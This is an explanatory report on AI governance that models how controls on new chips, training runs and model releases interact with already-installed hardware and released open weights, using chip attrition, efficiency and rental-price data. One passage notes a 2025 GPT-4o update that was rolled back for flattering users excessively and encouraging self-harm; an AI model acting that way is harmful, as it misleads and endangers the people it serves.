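# Controlling new AI chips and training runs when capable open models and hardware are already widespread

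## What stocks and flows mean for AI models and chips

Governments that want to limit the harm from advanced AI mostly act when a chip leaves the factory, a developer begins training a model, or a company publishes one. By late 2026, anyone can download capable AI models, and data centres around the world hold millions of the specialised chips that run them. Nobody can recall those models, and most chip rules apply at the point of sale. How much controls on new chips and models still reduce risk therefore depends on what people can do with the ones they already have.

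### Models and chips

The core of an AI model is a file of numbers called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. The weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they set how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the best downloadable models at around one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive.

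A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. Training takes far more hardware than inference. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run.

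The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it involves. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. One H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold, while ten thousand running at 40% of full speed would need about a month.

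Models also differ in who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and customers can use the model only through a service that the developer can monitor or withdraw. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", though most come without the training data or the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes how the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic face competition from cheaper, downloadable models made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

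### Which policies act on stocks and which on flows

A stock is everything that exists at a given moment, such as all installed AI chips or all downloaded copies of a model. A flow is what is added to the stock over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter or the models released in a year. For example, a law that requires airbags in new cars acts on the flow, so the stock of cars on the road changes only as fast as people replace old cars with new ones. The law exempts cars made before it took effect, which is known as grandfathering.

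A stock's attrition rate is the share of it that fails, is scrapped or is destroyed each year. Its half-life is the time it takes half of the stock to disappear if that rate stays constant. Chips leave the stock as they break down and owners replace them. Model weights have almost no attrition, because files do not wear out and a model survives as long as one person keeps a copy.

Most AI policy now in force acts on flows. Export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, are the hardware measure governments have implemented most fully, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended them to more sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Some proposals would act earlier in the supply chain. *Toward a Global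 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes quotas that would cap global production of high-performance chips.

Training thresholds, such as the EU's, apply to new training runs, while release rules apply to models about to be released. Under a voluntary US release rule, developers submit certain models for government testing before launch. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government may still review open-weight models later if their capabilities jump. If that review happens after the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

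Recalls, registries and inspections act on stocks. A recall withdraws something already in use. A registry records who holds which chips and where, and an inspection checks whether the record is accurate and what the chips are doing. No country has yet built a full registry or inspection system for AI chips, but both are central to most proposals for an international agreement.

Some measures affect both stocks and flows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out a scheme for tracking every new chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a controlled facility. This begins as a control on the flow, but over several years it would become a register of most of the stock. The new US rules also restrict renting advanced chips over the internet, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Such a rule applies even to chips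 installed long ago.

| Policy | Acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Flow of chips to certain countries | Chips already there |
| Production quotas | Flow of chips worldwide | All chips already made |
| Training thresholds | Flow of large training runs | Finished models, and runs below the threshold |
| Pre-release review | Flow of new models | Models already public |
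| Remote-access limits | Use of the chip stock by certain customers | Use by everyone else, and by the chips' owners |
| Recall of a model | Stock of models | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Chip registry and inspection | Stock of chips | Chips that nobody declares or finds |

### Why releasing weights is irreversible

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, limit their usage, investigate abuse, ban people, repair weak safeguards and switch the model off. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these powers over that copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety features and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats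 this loss of control as permanent because people can run their copies on private systems that no one monitors (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have removed the faulty one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) makes this comparison and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month from a single website. Taking a model down from such a site makes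 it harder to get but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

In a more drastic withdrawal, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which objected to the "recalling" of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The order was legally an export control, but its effect was a recall, which was possible only because customers had never held the weights.

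Even if everyone cooperated, an open release probably could not be undone in a way that others could trust. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for a model that never left the company that made it, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and the developer has no sure way of proving that the last one is gone. Tse and colleagues describe open release as irreversible, whereas the owner of a closed model can open it at any time. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so critics of openness are not the only ones who make this point.

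Users also value this permanence. The benefits of open weights that AISI lists include a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue, private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and safety research that requires direct access to the weights. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model need not worry about suddenly losing access to it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

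Released weights cannot be recalled, but they are more useful to some people than to others because running them takes chips. In economic terms, chips are a complement to weights, as ammunition is to guns. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, and they conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Controls on chips may therefore still limit what people do with released weights, at least while the models remain large.

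### The dispute over controls on new supply

Some argue that controls on new supply come too late. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that capable weights already circulate and are so easy to copy that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain them. Gomes adds that restrictions can even make things worse by driving users from auditable services to private hardware and smuggled chips. The paper cites DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company published in January 2025 despite severe US chip restrictions, and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up.

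Another example is the order against Anthropic, which the government lifted after nearly three weeks. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as evidence that a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards by then, which gave the government another reason to lift the order. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) draws the broadest policy conclusion, that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and let defensive AI tools spread widely.

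Supporters of controls accept that released models cannot be recalled, but argue that future models matter more. Barnett judges that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous and would let people keep running them, but would have states prohibit training runs above a set size. Preventing a dangerous model from being trained requires control of a few very large clusters, whereas containing it once it exists requires monitoring every small cluster that could run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible, the same fact that leads others to call controls futile.

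A further argument for this side is that leading chips are hard to stockpile, since a company has to keep buying new generations to stay competitive (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years and infers that any one sale has a fairly short-lived effect. If so, past sales matter less than their number suggests, but a ban on new sales has to stay in place to keep working.

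People can support controls on new models without wanting to ban open ones. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called such a ban a terrible idea but argued that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

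The weakness in the case for controlling new supply is the assumption that the existing stock will stay fairly harmless. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, existing chips can train a considerably better model each year.

For this reason some hold that neither approach works unless governments also locate the chips that already exist. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), knowing where chips are is often necessary for checking what they do, and a government that can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used for something else can be confident that no one is secretly developing dangerous AI. Strong mechanisms built into future chips might remove the need to locate them. Barnett, who favours limits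 on new training, also wants governments to find existing chips, but considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold and distributed. Finding existing chips is easier because a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The rest could still be a problem if it were enough for one large hidden training run. Rival states that agree to a halt need a nearly complete count, while a government that only wants to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities can leave some chips uncounted.

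Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. A limit on next year's chips does little against a criminal who runs an already public model on a few machines, but it could do a great deal against a far more capable model that nobody has trained yet.

### The quantities that decide the question

How far each position holds depends on four rates that people can measure, or at least estimate.

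- **How fast chips disappear.** If the attrition rate is high, the existing stock soon stops mattering and whoever controls new sales controls most of the computing power. If it is low, old chips can go on running old models for many years.
- **How fast released models improve.** People modify downloaded models and find better ways of running them, and developers publish stronger ones. One measure is the open-closed lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the closed model of equal capability. Recent estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* run from three to seven months, depending on the date and the kind of task.
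- **How fast defences improve.** A model that can break into today's computer networks is less dangerous once their owners have repaired the flaws it exploits, so the harm a fixed set of weights can do may shrink even though the weights themselves never change.
- **How much new supply adds.** If one year's production equals everything already installed, a control on sales covers half of all chips within a year, leaving attrition aside. If production adds only a tenth, the same control covers about 9%.

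## How a stock changes when only new supply is controlled

Three numbers determine how large a stock will be next year:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition rate) + new supply

A country that has 100,000 AI chips, loses 9% of them and buys 30,000 more ends the year with 121,000. A perfectly enforced export ban would stop the purchases and leave the country with 91,000. A production quota works more slowly. If every year the world made the same amount of computing power and lost 9% of its stock, the stock would keep growing until it reached about eleven times a year's output, the point at which losses would match production.

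When new supply stops altogether, a stock with attrition rate *a* falls to (1 − *a*)^*t* of its original size after *t* years. Setting that expression equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the half-life:

half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *a*)

At 9% attrition the half-life is a little over seven years. At 20% it is about three years, and at 50% exactly one.

### The size and growth of the chip stock

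*How to Catch a GPU* puts the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from the research group Epoch AI. This figure almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI keeps its ownership records in H100-equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million of them as the total sold by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips can be quite different because Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and one of Nvidia's older A100s as about a third of an H100.

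The total covers sales from 2022 to the end of 2025, so it is almost a year old by December 2026. Some of those chips had not yet been installed at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running then if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes two. The total also includes chips that have since failed.

Most manufacturers do not publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by likely prices. This method gave about 2.5 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive announced. An error of that size matters little when the total more than doubles every year.

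The stock of computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The flow, meaning the capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter, has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The two rates are close because a stock fed by a steadily growing flow eventually grows at the same rate as the flow. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in quantity.

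At 2.6-fold annual growth, the 20 million H100-equivalents that the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total at the end of 2025.

### Whether new chips will swamp the old ones

With growth this fast, governments might seem able to ignore the chips that already exist. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that from today they monitor every new chip perfectly and leave every old one alone. Total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and 9% of chips drop out each year. Starting from 100 units of computing power, the stock develops like this:

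| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips, unmonitored | 100 | 91 | 83 | 75 |
| New chips, monitored | 0 | 169 | 593 | 1,682 |
| Total | 100 | 260 | 676 | 1,758 |
| Old chips' share of the total | 100% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

Each year the old chips' share falls to 0.91 ÷ 2.6, or 35%, of what it was the year before. Almost all of that decline comes from growth in the total stock. Raising attrition from 9% to 20% would only lower the share after three years from 4% to 3%. Nvidia's past generations lost share in the same way, but more slowly. Epoch AI found that when the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, older generations tended to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction.

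Old chips' share of the world's computing capacity falls even faster when capacity is measured by the ability to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Newer chips are especially good at running agents, and the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the same year. If that pace continued, the old chips' share would be 20% after one year and below 1% after three.

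After three years, then, new chips far outnumber old ones. A control on new supply would leave only 75 units unmonitored by that point, 96% fewer than the 1,758 that would be unmonitored without it.

That result holds only if very few new chips escape monitoring. In the example, each year's new supply is about 1.7 times the stock at the start of that year. If 5% of new chips escaped monitoring, they would replace nearly all the old chips lost in the first year. Because supply grows quickly, leaks would then exceed losses, and after three years the unmonitored stock would be about 160 units instead of 75.

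Even a control without leaks leaves most of the old chips in place, since 75% of them still exist after three years. If all 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 had stayed unmonitored, about 15 million would still exist three years later. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would oblige states to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They answer the objection that new production will soon overwhelm the existing stock by arguing that the surviving chips still matter, because risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion.

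### Risks that depend on share and risks that depend on a minimum

Military and economic advantage depends mostly on how much computing power a state or company has compared with its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. A rival that began level with OpenAI and bought nothing would have ended the year with less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity, even if none of its chips had failed. A government can therefore keep a competitor behind by cutting off its supply of new chips, even if the competitor keeps every chip it has.

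If a certain amount of computation is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, anyone with that much can train one, however many chips the rest of the world owns. xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. A run of that size needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed for three months. That is around 1% of the 15 million old H100-equivalents left after three years.

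Finding most of the old chips would therefore not be enough against this kind of risk. If governments located 95% of them, the missing 5% would amount to 1 million H100-equivalents now and about 760,000 in three years. By then the missing chips would make up 0.2% of the world's computing power, which is negligible in a contest between great powers. But if their owners could bring them together, the chips would be enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

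Some risks depend on both the number of chips an attacker has and its share of total computing power. A criminal group that runs many copies of a model to commit fraud can do more with more chips, but the damage also depends on how much computing power banks and other targets devote to defence. A small hidden stock may still be enough to do harm, but that harm will not necessarily grow as the minimum computing power needed to cause it falls.

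### What happens when training needs less computation

The minimum will probably fall because training methods keep improving, which AI researchers call algorithmic progress. Hardware is improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. But better hardware helps only those who can buy new chips, while better methods can also run on five-year-old chips.

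In a second illustration, the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. An uncontrolled stock that gains no new chips and loses 9% of its existing ones each year can then support 3 × 0.91 ≈ 2.7 times as many runs at that capability as the year before. After three years, it can support about 20 times as many as at the start, although about a quarter of the chips are gone.

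Attrition cancels efficiency gains only if the share of chips that survives each year, multiplied by the factor by which efficiency improves, equals one. If efficiency triples each year, two-thirds of all chips would have to disappear annually, a half-life of less than eight months. At 9% annual attrition, efficiency could improve by only about 10% a year before the stock began to support more training runs.

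Controlling new chips still slows the growth of the danger a great deal, but does not reverse it. If uncontrolled supply also grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of possible runs would rise 7.8-fold a year, or about 475-fold in three years. With the control, the number rises 20-fold over the same period.

More efficient methods don't raise the old chips' share of total capacity, because new chips benefit from them too. After three years the old chips still provide only 4%, and whoever holds the other 96% can train far better models. The first illustration therefore still applies to a state worried about falling behind, while the second applies to anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability, as long as that capability remains as dangerous as it was.

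Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, partly because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. Their estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed. If training then became three times as efficient each year, in one year the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24-FLOP model with about eight months of training, and in three years with 27 days. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

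Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they want the treaty to restrict research into better algorithms. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, thinks controls based on computing power would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

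### How fast efficiency is improving

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) summarises the study as finding that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.83-fold a year, for a total gain of 22,000-fold over the period it covered. At roughly that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The study describes past models, and the same rate may not hold in late 2026.

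Later estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from 2024 research, while Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale and estimates how much less computation later models needed to reach the same level. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there are few models to compare.

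For the question of old chips, the spread matters less than it might seem:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in runs a fixed stock supports, at 9% attrition | Attrition needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 1.8-fold | 50% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 2.7-fold | 67% |
| 6-fold (high end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 5.5-fold | 83% |
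| 10-fold (median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 9.1-fold | 90% |
| 60-fold (highest estimate that Barnett cites) | 55-fold | 98% |

Even at the low estimate of a twofold gain per year, half of all chips would have to disappear each year to keep the number of runs constant. The choice of estimate still affects how much time governments have. The computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 100 in almost seven years if the yearly gain is twofold, in a little over four if it is threefold, and in two if it is tenfold.

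A more serious problem with the second illustration is that someone with a fixed number of chips may not get these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on the size of training runs rather than on time. Two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Both save proportionally more computation in large runs than in small ones, and the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year.

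If that is right, the owner of a small or fixed cluster gains less than threefold a year. How much less is unclear, partly because the argument extrapolates from experiments. But the gain would have to be very small for attrition to outweigh it. If a fixed stock got only three months' worth of normal progress each year, the computation needed would still fall 1.3-fold a year, more than the 1.1-fold that 9% attrition can offset.

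Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, about two years of average progress in one step. A limit that governments tighten threefold every year could keep up with steady improvement but might suddenly become far too loose after an invention like that.

Controls on chips would probably not slow this progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips. The computation needed for the most demanding improvements doubled each year, so a cap would block some of them. But methods spread through papers and published code, so any that were still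 developed could reach the owners of old chips.

Automation could speed up algorithmic progress further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2025 that this progress consists largely of ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. Epoch AI found that by October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Heavier use does not prove faster progress, but if agents find better training methods more quickly than people did, estimates based on the rate of progress in models from before 2024 will understate what old chips can do.

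## How fast installed AI chips fail or fall out of use

What old chips can do in five or ten years also depends on how many are still running. A chip may stop being used because it breaks or no longer earns enough to be worth running. Developers may also stop using a design for their largest training runs while it still works and makes money in other uses. Quoted lifespans range from one year to more than eight, largely because people measure different things.

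### Physical failure

The shortest estimate in circulation for how long AI chips last is one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributed it to an unnamed Google architect talking about GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI work. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traced the quote to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to show an interview by a firm that pays industry insiders for their opinions. The architect guessed that a heavily used GPU would last three years at most, but gave no failure data.

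Much better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate what share of a group is still alive at each age, even when some members leave the study early.

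Titan's GPUs sat in cages stacked three high, cooled by air blown in from below. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage, which was the coolest, still worked after three years. After six years, over 90% still worked in that cage's coolest positions and over 60% in its warmest. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 2% a year in the coolest positions and up to 8% in the warmest. GPUs in the top cage fared worse. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that reliability closely followed the details of the cooling system and how the scheduler assigned jobs.

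Some of Titan's failures came from defective parts. Its operators had to carry out three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. According to a reader's notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a failing resistor led to a round of GPU swaps in 2017, and GPUs from the older batch lost their connection to the rest of the machine more often. A similar defect in a popular AI chip could shorten the life of a large part of the world's stock, but nobody could rely on that in advance.

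Titan's GPUs are old, and newer ones draw more power, which may make them less reliable. The evidence on newer chips is mostly anecdotal, but it also suggests long lives. Summit, Titan's successor, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to replace them in large numbers. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google reports running eight-year-old chips of its own design at full load. Both companies have an interest in long lifespans, since they profit from renting out old chips.

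### Why 9% a year is probably too high

Analysts often assume that 9% of AI chips fail each year. The number goes back to Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on 16,384 H100s. Unplanned faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, which makes 220. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

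Adding the rarer GPU faults on Meta's list, such as bad temperature sensors and silent calculation errors, would raise the rate to 11%.

But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many chips Meta lost for good. The GPUs in such a run work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job, and one unreliable GPU can cause several interruptions. Engineers can restart the job with a spare while they reset or repair the faulty unit. Fifty-four days is also a short period for projecting failure rates over years of use, especially because manufacturing defects tend to show up early.

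Error counts can greatly overstate how many GPUs are lost. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. It reports 63,253 errors on 848 A100s and A40s, a related model. That is an average of about 32 errors per GPU per year, but a reset or reboot was usually enough to fix them. One GPU caused 99% of the most common type of error, and the servers were available 99.5% of the time.

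Uncorrectable memory faults affected six of the 848 GPUs, mostly during initial testing, and the operators probably replaced all six. Losing six GPUs in 855 days would be a rate of 0.3% a year, but the true rate must be higher because Cui and colleagues do not count GPUs that operators replaced for other reasons. The A100s were also busy only about half the time. Delta's 320 H100s were still in early deployment and mostly idle.

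Small differences in the annual rate have a large effect over a decade:

| Chips lost each year | Half-life | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 90% | 82% |
| 4% | 17 years | 82% | 66% |
| 9% | 7 years | 62% | 39% |

For well-cooled chips, a rate of 2% to 4% fits the records from Titan and Delta better than 9% does. But the half-lives assume that the rate stays constant, and no data centre has run modern AI chips long enough to test that. For cars, the rate rises with age. Jacobsen and van Benthem found in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* that Americans scrap 1.6% of two-year-old cars each year but 14% of 19-year-old ones. If chips age in the same way, far fewer will survive a second decade than the table implies.

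### The dispute over economic life

A chip can lose most of its value while it still works, and investors have argued since 2025 about how fast this happens. They disagree about depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading a machine's cost over its expected useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs its owner $10,000 a year if depreciated over four years. Assuming an eight-year life for the same chip halves the annual cost and raises reported profits.

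Large technology companies assume that AI chips stay useful for five or six years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a 2025 Princeton analysis by Kshirsagar, puts the real figure at one to three years. It relies partly on the Google architect's guess, which is weak evidence, but also on the speed of technical progress, which is stronger. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times faster than the H100, so a company with three-year-old chips may be unable to compete even if all of them still work.

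Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, made a similar criticism, estimating that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). The same article reports a reply from analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, who argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch and that demand for inference would keep older chips in use. They also expected Chinese buyers to seek old chips, partly through the black market.

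At the end of 2025, rental prices seemed to support the critics. Kshirsagar's follow-up at Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*, reported that the hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 to about $2.10, and that an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour. Kshirsagar took this to mean that owners were earning little more than their running costs.

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price, and some signed contracts running until 2028. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that H100s for rent without a contract were sold out from February. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that in September another index showed H100 rents up 22% in a month to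 $3.28 an hour, about half the rent of the much newer B200.

Resale values have held up too. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value since 2022, and the six-year-old A100 has kept most of its value. In *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Duprey (2026) counts the rents customers pay for older chips as evidence against Burry's warning.

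These rental prices are hard to compare because advertised prices can differ from what renters pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded a weekly rise in H100 rents in late November.

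The 2026 prices suggest that an economic life of one to three years is much too short, at least while chips are scarce. They don't prove that the companies' accounts are right, because, as Rajgopal notes, a chip can keep working without earning back what it cost. But the accounts matter little for controlling the stock of chips. Even Princeton CITP expects old chips to sell, though at low prices. A chip resold after losing 80% of its value is still part of the stock, and more people can afford it.

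### Use in the largest training runs

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier. Its researchers identified the chips used to train 149 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when released. For each chip design, they measured the time from its release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. They excluded designs used to train one of these models within the past seven months, since those designs might be used for another. For designs at least as new as the V100, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next had been shorter than seven months.

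The five recent designs that remained had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Five designs are a small sample, and the figures slightly overstate lifespans because developers usually publish a model weeks or months after training ends.

Chips of a design that drops out of this group can still train the same models as before, but rivals with newer chips now train much larger ones. The 3.9-year figure is therefore useful for understanding competition between developers, but of little use for judging risks that depend only on a minimum amount of computing power.

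### Why cutting supply keeps old chips in use

A chip's economic life and the time it spends in use at the frontier both depend on when better chips come onto the market, so a government that stops the supply of new chips also removes the main reason to discard old ones.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, sets out a simple model of when a firm should retire a machine. Its upkeep costs rise with age, and the firm should retire it at the age *T* at which

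*NR* − *C*(*T*) = *r* × *Π*

*NR* is the machine's yearly revenue before upkeep and *C*(*T*) is its yearly upkeep cost at that age, so the left side is what the old machine still earns. *Π* is the total value of the profits the firm could make by switching to new machines and *r* is the interest rate, so the right side is what the firm gives up each year by keeping the old machine.

The power and money used to run old chips would often produce more if they went to newer ones. Goedecke cites figures that put Nvidia's B100 at five times the work of an A100 for twice the power. On those figures, a data centre that can't get more electricity could produce 2.5 times as much by replacing its A100s with B100s, so it may throw out A100s that still make money. Similarly, Oak Ridge retired its Titan supercomputer while it could still run, because the laboratory got more from spending its money on Summit.

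If nobody can buy a B100, the right side falls to zero. The owner then keeps each A100 until upkeep costs more than the chip earns. Scarcer computing power also raises the chip's earnings, which delays retirement further. Chips then leave the stock mainly because they break, rather than because they become obsolete.

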